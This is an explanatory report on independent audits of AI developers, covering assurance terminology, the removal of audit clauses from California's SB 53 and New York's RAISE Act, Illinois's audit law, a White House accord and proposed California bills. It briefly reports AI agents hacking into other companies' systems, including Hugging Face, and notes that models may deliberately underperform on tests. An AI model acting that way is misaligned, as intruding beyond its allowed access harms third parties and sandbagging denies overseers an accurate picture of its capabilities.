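# Independent Audits in High-Risk AI Rules: Why They Were Removed and What Could Replace Them

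## What an independent audit is and what the other checks are

An independent audit of an AI system or company is a structured check of the developer's claims or its compliance with the law. An outside body with no stake in the result carries it out, using information that is not public. Accountants have long done this for company accounts, and private laboratories for electrical goods. Several AI laws and bills once required developers to undergo such audits, but legislators removed the requirement from several of them before they took effect. The requirement has been returning since mid-2026, first in Illinois.

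Assurance is a wider term than audit, and covers any process that gives outsiders justified confidence in a claim about a system or a company. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that developers, the businesses that deploy their products, and specialist outside firms can all do this work. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital-rights group, lists the forms that recent proposals take: independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models (independent verification organisations), a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors embedded inside AI companies. Much of the dispute over audits is about which of these, if any, should back up or replace the company's own claims.

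### Two families of rules

A high-risk AI system faces stricter legal duties because of its use, such as in hiring, credit or policing, even if its technology is ordinary. The European Union's AI Act is the main law of this kind. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools is a small, early example. These laws address the risk that a system can repeat a wrong or unfair decision across thousands of people.

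Laws on frontier developers apply to companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these companies by training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model) and revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses capability, and defines a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. It proposes that auditors cover deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms (such as emotional dependence on a chatbot). It also proposes that they examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use.

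The two families both apply when someone builds a hiring tool on top of a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the firm selling the tool would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model. Likewise, a clean audit of the model's developer is weak evidence about how a particular employer has set its cut-off score.

### First, second and third parties

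Product-safety specialists classify those who check a product by their role in its sale. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines the first party as the supplier, the second as the purchaser or user, and the third as an independent body with no interest in the transactions between them. Government has a separate role.

Writers on AI audits use "first party," "second party" and "third party" differently from product-safety engineers. The first party is still the company assessing itself. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) explains that a second party is a reviewer who has a contract with that company, and that "third party" is reserved for more independent reviewers. So an auditor that an AI company hires and pays is a third party to a product-safety engineer and quite possibly a second party to an AI researcher. Keeping the product-safety meaning and treating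 payment as a separate question is clearer, because almost any outsider with deep access to a company will have some contract with it.

### How an audit differs from its neighbours

An audit is a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering records and other information and judging how far they meet set requirements, according to the international vocabulary standard quoted in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that a product or organisation meets requirements. Much of what people call AI auditing falls short of the standard's definition of an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found that most had no external, independent auditor and about two thirds were concepts or proposals.

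A model evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it gives usable help with a cyberattack, and a developer can run one alone. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but also has to verify claims and reach a judgement about them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate facts from those who analyse existing evidence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, generates facts when it tests for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on sabotage risk. Buck thinks the skills are different enough that one organisation perhaps should not do both, and complains that *Frontier AI Auditing* does not distinguish them. A statute that requires "testing by a third party" may therefore produce new facts but no overall judgement.

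Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to make the system misbehave. Bogen points out that a search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of people who are free to explore, whereas a test of one safeguard needs specialists and a fixed protocol. A red team's failure to find problems does not show that the system has none. An outside tester is also not necessarily an auditor. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some assessors as adding expertise or capacity to the developer's own testing, with less emphasis on evaluating the developer's safety claims.

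In certification, a third party reviews test results or an audit report and then issues a statement that the product, process or system meets the requirements. When the supplier issues that statement itself, engineers call it a supplier's declaration of conformity. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is internal control, under which the provider checks and declares its own compliance (Annex VI). A notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, carries out the alternative procedure (Annex VII). Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers' declarations generally suit cases where the consequences of failure are low, suitable penalties exist for selling non-compliant products, or those products can be removed from the market. One of the main questions in the dispute over self-certification is whether AI systems fit any of those descriptions. Accreditation assesses the competence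 of those who carry out the checks.

In the debate over AI rules, "inspection" nearly always means inspection by the state. A regulator's staff use legal powers to demand documents, test a system or question a company. In the EU, this is done by market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale and can order a correction or withdrawal. Inspection also has a technical sense, in which any party may examine a product and assess it against requirements, often using professional judgement.

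### Six questions about any check

A check's name matters less than who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, what the checker compares it with, who reads the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

The company under review usually both chooses and pays its auditor, which is called the auditee-pays model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. US government testers have evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without any private information from the company. Mixed designs also exist. In a 2022 settlement over discriminatory housing advertisements, Meta had to propose an independent reviewer, and the Justice Department could accept Meta's choice or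 ask a court to pick someone else.

Two audits of hiring software that Bogen compares show how much an audit's independence depends on the contract. HireVue hired an audit firm, ORCAA, to examine its video-interview assessments, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics instead paid academics through a research grant to their university, before they delivered any results, and gave up the right to edit their findings. The researchers published the contract, protocol and budget. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for an apparent conflict of interest.

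Access ranges from black-box, where the checker can only send inputs and read outputs, to white-box, where the checker sees the model's internal workings and training data. Brundage and colleagues add records from outside the model, such as board minutes, incident reports, compute logs and staff interviews, and propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels that measures how much an auditor takes on trust. Many checkers get far less access than this. Assurance firms told the UK government that a lack of information hindered their work, and journalists and independent academics often have only the public version of a product.

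An audit can check compliance with a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. Empty promises are easy to meet, so a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety" will pass. Standards can also leave out important risks. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element. Even honest parties can disagree about how to measure compliance. The lending company Upstart and its outside monitor reached an impasse over how to treat statistical uncertainty when looking for a less discriminatory lending model.

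A common proposal is to give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes the regulator, and publish a redacted version. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult, because the assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion and the public has to trust the assessor to have drawn it correctly. A bad result may block a sale, trigger a fine, or have no consequences. Bogen cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations.

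The table gives the usual form of five arrangements, though some statutes differ. A licensed verifier is a private body that the state has approved to do the checking. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration already uses a similar system for American workplace safety. It recognises private laboratories to certify equipment, and audits the laboratories.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Yardstick | Who reads the result | After a bad result |
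|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent audit** | Usually the company | Usually the company | Non-public records, systems and staff, within the agreed scope | Law, standard or company claims | Company in full; others often in summary | Whatever the law or contract provides |
| **Internal control** | The company, from its own staff | The company | Potentially everything | Legal requirements, often through a technical standard | Company; regulator on request | Company should fix the fault before declaring compliance |
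| **Regulator inspection** | The state | Mostly taxpayers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Law | Regulator; public if it acts | Correction, withdrawal or fine |
| **Licensed verifier** | Company, from an approved list | Usually the company | What the licensing rules require | Standard that the state accepts | Company and state; public may see a certificate | No certificate; a careless verifier can lose its licence |
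| **Public disclosure alone** | Nobody; any reader may check | The reader | What the company publishes | The reader's own | Everyone | Bad publicity, lost sales, perhaps a lawsuit |

Public disclosure looks weak compared with the other checks, but it costs little and gives every other checker public statements to hold the developer to. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a foundation for audits. They argue against relying on it alone because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

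### Compliance, process and behaviour

People also use "audit" for checks on three different things. An audit of legal compliance determines whether a company did what the law requires, such as keeping adequate technical records, which a company can do even if its product is bad.

An audit of internal processes looks at how the company makes decisions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions to check whether they did it, and a scale for grading the process and its outcomes. Such findings help predict whether the company will catch its next mistake, but they do not give an error rate.

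A test of the model shows how the tested version responds to the tested inputs. It is poor evidence of how the next version will behave, or of what staff did with the last warning. Outputs also don't always reveal the reasons behind them. Bogen notes that a system can pass a statistical test for bias and still rely on unacceptable stereotypes to reach its answers. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system or company from one part of it.

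### Example: a hiring tool with a claimed error rate

Suppose a vendor advertises that its software for screening job applications has a 5 percent error rate, meaning that it wrongly rejects five of every 100 qualified applicants. The figure comes from a test on 1,000 past applicants whom recruiters had judged qualified, 800 men and 200 women. The software rejected 24 of the men (3 percent) and 26 of the women (13 percent), 50 people in all. The advertisement leaves out these details, and it also doesn't mention that the vendor ran two other tests with worse results and has updated the software since.

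With public disclosure alone, a careful buyer could notice that the advertisement has no breakdown by sex and no version number. If the tool were open to outsiders, researchers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. They might well detect the gap, but they could not discover the two unpublished tests.

Under internal control, the vendor's staff can see all of it, but they may not look. If they measure only the overall error rate, nobody calculates the 13 percent, and the vendor can sign its declaration in good faith.

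An independent auditor with access to the test records could find the other two tests, notice the change of version and recalculate the rates by sex. But the findings depend on the scope of the contract. An auditor hired only to check whether the published test produced a 5 percent error rate will truthfully report that it did. If the vendor never recorded applicants' sex, even an auditor with a broad contract will not be able to calculate the rates by sex quickly.

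A licensed verifier would apply the same standard to every vendor, so the results would be comparable, but they would depend on which standard was chosen. A common measure in American employment testing is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most favoured group. A ratio below 80 percent is customarily treated as a warning sign. In this test the software passed 87 percent of the women and 97 percent of the men, a ratio of about 90 percent. It would be certified under that measure, although it wrongly rejects qualified women more than four times as often as qualified men. A standard that required error rates for each group would reveal this disparity.

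A regulator could demand to see every test, run its own, and take the product off the market. But it would first need a reason to investigate, and rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone why. The tool might screen a great many people before complaints formed a pattern.

If the checker examines the tool only at the vendor, none of the five would show how often the tool errs for a particular employer, whose applicants may be very different from the 1,000 in the test. Somebody has to measure that error rate where the employer uses the tool.

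## How audit duties entered American AI bills and were taken out

Three bills on frontier AI, two in California and one in New York, at some stage required developers to hire outside auditors. None of those requirements is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Legislators added an audit clause to its successor, SB 53, in July 2025 and removed it about seven weeks later. New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and the amended act of March 2026 has no annual audit requirement. Since then, however, Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, in July 2026, six large companies have told the White House that they will hire auditors, and a Californian legislator has proposed putting state-assigned evaluators inside the biggest developers.

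Much of the record for California comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing. Each analysis covers the bill's text, the amendments its author has accepted, and letters from supporters and opponents. Under its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee also added audit requirements to both SB 1047 and SB 53. Bauer-Kahan is the author of the December 2026 proposal.

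### SB 1047: from a certificate to an annual audit

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

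The committee's amendments of June 2024 would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance before using a covered model or offering it to the public (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). Only an auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have issued the certificate. This was close to the licensed-verifier arrangement.

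The version the legislature passed that August replaced the certificate with an annual audit, starting in 2026. Developers would have hired third-party auditors to assess their compliance with the bill, and a state Board of Frontier Models would have helped set auditing standards. The public and the Attorney General would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full ones. The audit would have begun two years earlier than the certificate but had less force, because a developer with a bad audit report could have kept its model on the market unless the state went to court.

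Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols.

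He did not single out the audit. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether he would have accepted one in a narrower bill.

### SB 53 gains an audit clause

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report favoured independent third-party assessment alongside transparency. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he expanded it into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expanded bill required developers to publish a safety and security protocol and to report on each new model, but it did not require audits.

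A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 53, and Wiener agreed to the change. The committee's hearing document of 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), noted that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act had both required audits and that the working group had recommended third-party assessment.

The clause would have taken effect on 1 January 2030. At least once a year, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to report on two matters:

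- whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, with any instances of substantial noncompliance in the past year;
- any places where the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell whether the developer had complied.

The auditor's team would have needed someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, and any other material the auditor reasonably needed. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit.

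The public would have seen very little of this. The summaries would have been exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General's annual report would have included only anonymised, aggregated information about them. Because so few companies were above the threshold, even that report could have been hard to write without identifying one of them.

Suppose a developer promised in its protocol to test every new model for help with making biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scored above a stated level. If the company released a model without running the test, the auditor would have reported noncompliance. If the company promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor would have reported that the promise was too vague to check. But if the company set the level far too high and every model passed, the auditor could have given it a clean report, because the clause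 did not require the auditor to judge whether the protocol was adequate.

This job was much narrower than the one in SB 1047, where the auditor would have checked the company against duties set by the state. It was also narrower than the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Having the auditor report unclear promises was still a useful addition, because a company that must follow its own protocol has a reason to write a vague one.

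The clause let the developer choose its auditor and set up no accreditation system. An auditor who broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which was probably small compared with the fee for auditing a frontier developer. The developer faced up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and up to $10 million for a later one.

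The late start was a concession to commenters on the working group's draft, who had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, no settled standards for evaluation, and obstacles to getting access to the models. The committee replied that a legal requirement would help create a market for audits, and that four years would give it time to grow.

### SB 53 loses it again

The amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the audit. The committee's next hearing document, *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, lists it first among a dozen or so changes made "to address opposition concerns". Several others also reduced what outsiders could learn or what the state could do:

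| | July 2025 text | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside audit** | Annual from 2030 | None |
| **Revenue above which the main duties apply** | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| **Highest civil penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Risk assessments of models used internally** | Published | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |
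| **Theft of a model's weights** | Reportable in every case | Reportable if it results in death or injury |

The committee pointed out that outside red-teamers and auditors would lose the bill's whistleblower protections because it no longer covered contractors. A developer could still hire outside assessors voluntarily, but an assessor who found something alarming would have less legal protection for reporting it to the authorities.

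The only reason on the record is that the author narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee did not say which opponent had asked for which change. Business groups that opposed the bill included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended.

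These groups' letters do not show who wanted the audit removed. The letters in the July document were about the 8 July text, which did not yet include the audit. In the September letter, the three groups that opposed the bill unless amended thanked Wiener for recent improvements. In the passages the committee reproduced, they also objected to the revenue threshold, the handling of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but did not discuss the audit, which had already been removed.

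Anthropic supported the September version of SB 53. In its letter, the company praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure rather than the previous year's prescriptive technical mandates. The letter shows that Anthropic was content with a bill that had no audit requirement, but not that it had asked for the requirement to be removed.

Wiener may also have given up the audit to avoid another veto, since Newsom had to decide on the bill within weeks and had rejected its predecessor. But the committee's documents do not attribute the change to the governor, and his own working group had favoured outside assessment. A simpler explanation is that the audit duty was easy to give up because it was not due to start until 2030, so removing it changed nothing that any company had to do in the next four years.

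Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto. The law replaces the audit with disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to several matters, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, and a company that used none can apparently comply by saying so. According to the committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

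Even this disclosure is less detailed than the one in Wiener's text of 8 July, which would have required a developer to reveal how much access an outside assessor had before release and for how long, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the work or on what the assessor could publish. Readers could have used those details to judge how much weight to give the assessment.

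The signed law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to follow its own framework, and it prohibits materially false statements about compliance. Violations are hard to detect, though, because the state depends on the company's own publications, incident reports and employees who come forward. The July text would have required an auditor to check for violations every year.

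### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses in June 2025. The Californian committee said the act required large developers to have their compliance independently audited, and called this arguably the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53 as it then stood. RAISE was also stricter on incident reporting and penalties. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, against 15 days in California, and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

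In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes in its next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on those terms in December 2025 and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended act does not require an annual audit. It instead requires a published safety framework modelled on California's, keeps the 72-hour deadline, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

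Hochul explained the agreed changes only in general terms, presenting the law as building on California's framework and giving the two states a common benchmark. It is reasonable to infer that the audit requirement was removed for the same reason, because California had dropped its own audit clause three months before she signed. Technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied against RAISE, but they objected to much more than auditing, so their opposition does not show who asked for the audit requirement to be removed.

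California and New York influenced each other's bills. In July 2025, the California committee cited New York's passage of RAISE as a reason to add an audit to SB 53. By December, New York could match California only by having no audit requirement.

### Colorado: no audit to remove

Colorado's law, unlike SB 53 and RAISE, regulates high-risk systems. The state passed it in 2024 (SB 24-205), postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The replacement is a major retreat in American AI regulation, and it is easily mistaken for another case in which an audit requirement was removed.

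The 2024 law required organisations that used high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, complete impact assessments and review each system every year for discrimination. It never required an external audit, and organisations could do the assessments and reviews themselves or hire a contractor. In product-safety terms, this was mostly first-party checking, though the Attorney General could demand the documents.

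Colorado's experience is therefore evidence that broad duties on high-risk AI are hard to keep in force, but not evidence of opposition to outside auditors in particular.

### Illinois enacts an audit duty

Illinois brought the requirement back with its AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026. The act applies to developers above set thresholds and specifies what the audit must cover, what conditions an auditor must meet, and what must be published.

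The law weakens the explanation that earlier audit duties were removed because no American state could get one for AI developers past both its legislature and its governor. It does not yet show that such audits work.

That September, by contrast, California Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

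### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. They also said they would work to stop their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, linked the accord to growing pressure on the administration after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent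 of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

The promise to use auditors had no deadline at first. In early December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Standards on internal controls and reviews by company boards have deadlines in January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

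The dates make the promise easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the accord remains voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The designers' intentions are also a loose standard for an audit. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is plainly not working as its designers intended, so an auditor should count that as a failure. A model that gives dangerous help because nobody thought to prevent it is harder to judge, because an auditor who looks only at the designers' intentions may not address whether those intentions were adequate. The SB 53 clause of July 2025 had a similar weakness, but it gave the auditor a legal right to documents and required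 that the Attorney General receive a summary.

The accord casts some doubt on the timetable in that clause. California's legislators thought auditors would need until 2030 to be ready, but the six companies have now agreed to find them by the end of 2026. This shows that the companies expect to find auditors to hire, but it doesn't show whether those auditors will have the skill and access to do the work well.

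### California's proposed ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session. The bill would amend SB 53, and it goes further than the audit clause her committee added to SB 53 in 2025. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

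Under SB 1047, SB 53 and the White House accord, the developer picks its own auditor. If the state assigned the auditor, the developer would lose that choice. An embedded evaluator could also follow a company's work as it happens, whereas an annual auditor mostly reconstructs it afterwards.

The proposal's other main parts are:

- **Coverage.** The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 uses revenue of $500 million, which can miss a company that spends heavily before it sells much.
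- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Incident reports.** The deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- **Emergency orders.** The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek reported in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

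Bauer-Kahan argues that SB 53 has left the public dependent on what companies choose to reveal. Her main example is the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She says it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report to the government on that or any other incident of the past year. The September 2025 amendments probably contributed to the doubt, because they limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause death, injury or other serious harm. An intrusion into another company's computers may cause none of these and still be an important warning.

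A companion bill from Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. Newsweek lists Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and Secure AI Project as sponsors of both bills. Encode and Secure AI Project had also backed SB 53.

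Both bills are at the start of the legislative process, during which SB 53 lost its audit requirement. Congress also has a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced. For three years after enactment, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it as drafted, it could block parts of the Californian proposals and perhaps the Illinois audit duty.

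## The case for requiring outside audits

The case for mandatory audits starts from a gap in knowledge. A company that builds a frontier model knows far more about it than customers, regulators or the public do, and it makes more money if they believe the model is safe. Supporters of audits reason as follows:

1. The developer has the best information about what its system can do, how it has failed and how well its safeguards work.
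2. The developer gains from a favourable account, so outsiders have reason to doubt that account even when it is true.
3. Publication can't settle the matter, because some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret.
4. Somebody independent therefore has to examine the confidential evidence and report a conclusion.

Supporters want the law to require outside audits because, when audits are voluntary, a company can refuse one or decide what the auditor examines, when the work happens and what anyone else gets to read.

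*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents much of this case for algorithms in general, using evidence from industries that already have auditors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the report of Governor Newsom's working group, applies similar reasoning to frontier models.

The most detailed plan comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summed up its idea as not letting AI companies grade their own homework. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if audits became compulsory.

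### What companies know and what they admit

Bommasani and colleagues support the first two steps with history. In 1954, American tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about the dangers of smoking, while research they privately funded confirmed them. Oil companies did something similar. Exxon's scientists projected global warming about as well as independent academics did, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both industries, much of what the companies had known came out only after long delays, and the tobacco companies eventually paid more than $200 billion under a legal settlement.

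These cases are good evidence that companies can hide what they know for decades, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have solved the problem. Independent scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. An auditor could have revealed that the companies' own research supported the outside scientists' findings. That would have made the campaign of doubt much harder to sustain, but somebody would still have had to act on what the auditor found.

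The argument also holds when companies are honest. Brundage and colleagues point out that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, and that commercial deadlines pressure safety staff to approve products early. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management.

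A developer may also not understand its own product. Bommasani and colleagues think developers alone cannot fully grasp the risks of a technology this new and widely used. There is some direct evidence that outsiders help. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models, and the developers fixed them before release. But those testers were public bodies, so this evidence supports outside checking in general more than private auditors. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, both because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep any one institution from having too much power over AI.

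### Why publication is not enough

Developers could publish more. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models in use. They think companies could disclose more with little harm to trade secrets or security, since competitors already know much of the information.

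Better disclosure rules would not be enough if some secrecy is justified, as Brundage and colleagues argue. A detailed account of how a safeguard works can help somebody defeat it, and a detailed account of how a model might assist with a biological weapon is itself dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also expect non-public information to matter more over time. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where no outsider can test them. As systems become more complicated, their outputs will reveal less about how they were produced, and models may even deliberately underperform on tests.

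An auditor can deal with some of this by reading the full document and telling the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. METR did this for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Why supporters want a legal duty

Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing practice in January 2026 and found that developers and outside assessors usually worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. They also needed the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gave them a reason to soften criticism.

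Raji and colleagues found the same problem in audits of hiring software. Pymetrics, for example, helped frame the questions its academic auditors would ask. Raji and colleagues concluded that if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

This is a good argument against letting the company set the terms of its audit, but requiring an audit by law doesn't automatically change those terms. A law can require an annual audit and still let the company limit what the auditor sees, or choose the auditor, as the short-lived audit clause in SB 53 did.

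The other reason to require audits by law is that only a legal requirement covers companies that would rather not take part. Audits cost money, so a careful company that pays for them is at a disadvantage against a careless one that makes the same safety claims without evidence. Customers and insurers might eventually insist on audits, but some developers have few customers to lose. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. They also found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked less consistently with outside assessors than OpenAI and Anthropic had. Illinois has now enacted a legal requirement in SB 315.

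The best-known supporters of outside audits are cautious about requiring them by law. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the organisation's goal as making audits "effective and universal". But *Frontier AI Auditing* formally recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. Brundage and colleagues discuss a general mandate as a hedge in case market pressure fails, and warn that it could burden companies without improving safety.

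The California report is more cautious still. Bommasani and colleagues adopt the motto "trust but verify" and call third-party risk assessment essential, but they endorse no particular bill. They give three advantages of outside evaluators: there are thousands of them, they come from many backgrounds, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. The first two describe a large community of researchers better than one appointed auditor. Accordingly, the report's most concrete proposal on the subject is a legal safe harbour for researchers, since many companies' terms of service forbid testing that would expose flaws.

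This helps explain how the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could describe SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations even after the bill lost its audit clause.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and the way it makes decisions. They give four ways in which an accurate audit of a single model could mislead people about the company:

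- The company may have other, riskier models, such as research versions or a special version for one customer.
- The company may change the product after the audit. If it gives a chatbot a new tool or loosens a filter, the old results may no longer apply, even though the underlying model is the same.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of small tasks.
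- The public product may be secure while the company's internal network is not. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it without any of the safeguards.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the same shift, from auditing models to auditing organisations, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. They also discuss weaknesses in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

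An audit this broad needs broad access. Auditors would see internal records, interview staff, and test versions of a model with its safeguards switched off, to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. To protect the company's secrets, auditors might work on its premises or on monitored laptops, with sensitive material divided among members of the team. The company should not watch the tests or train its models on them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

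### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show that difference. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
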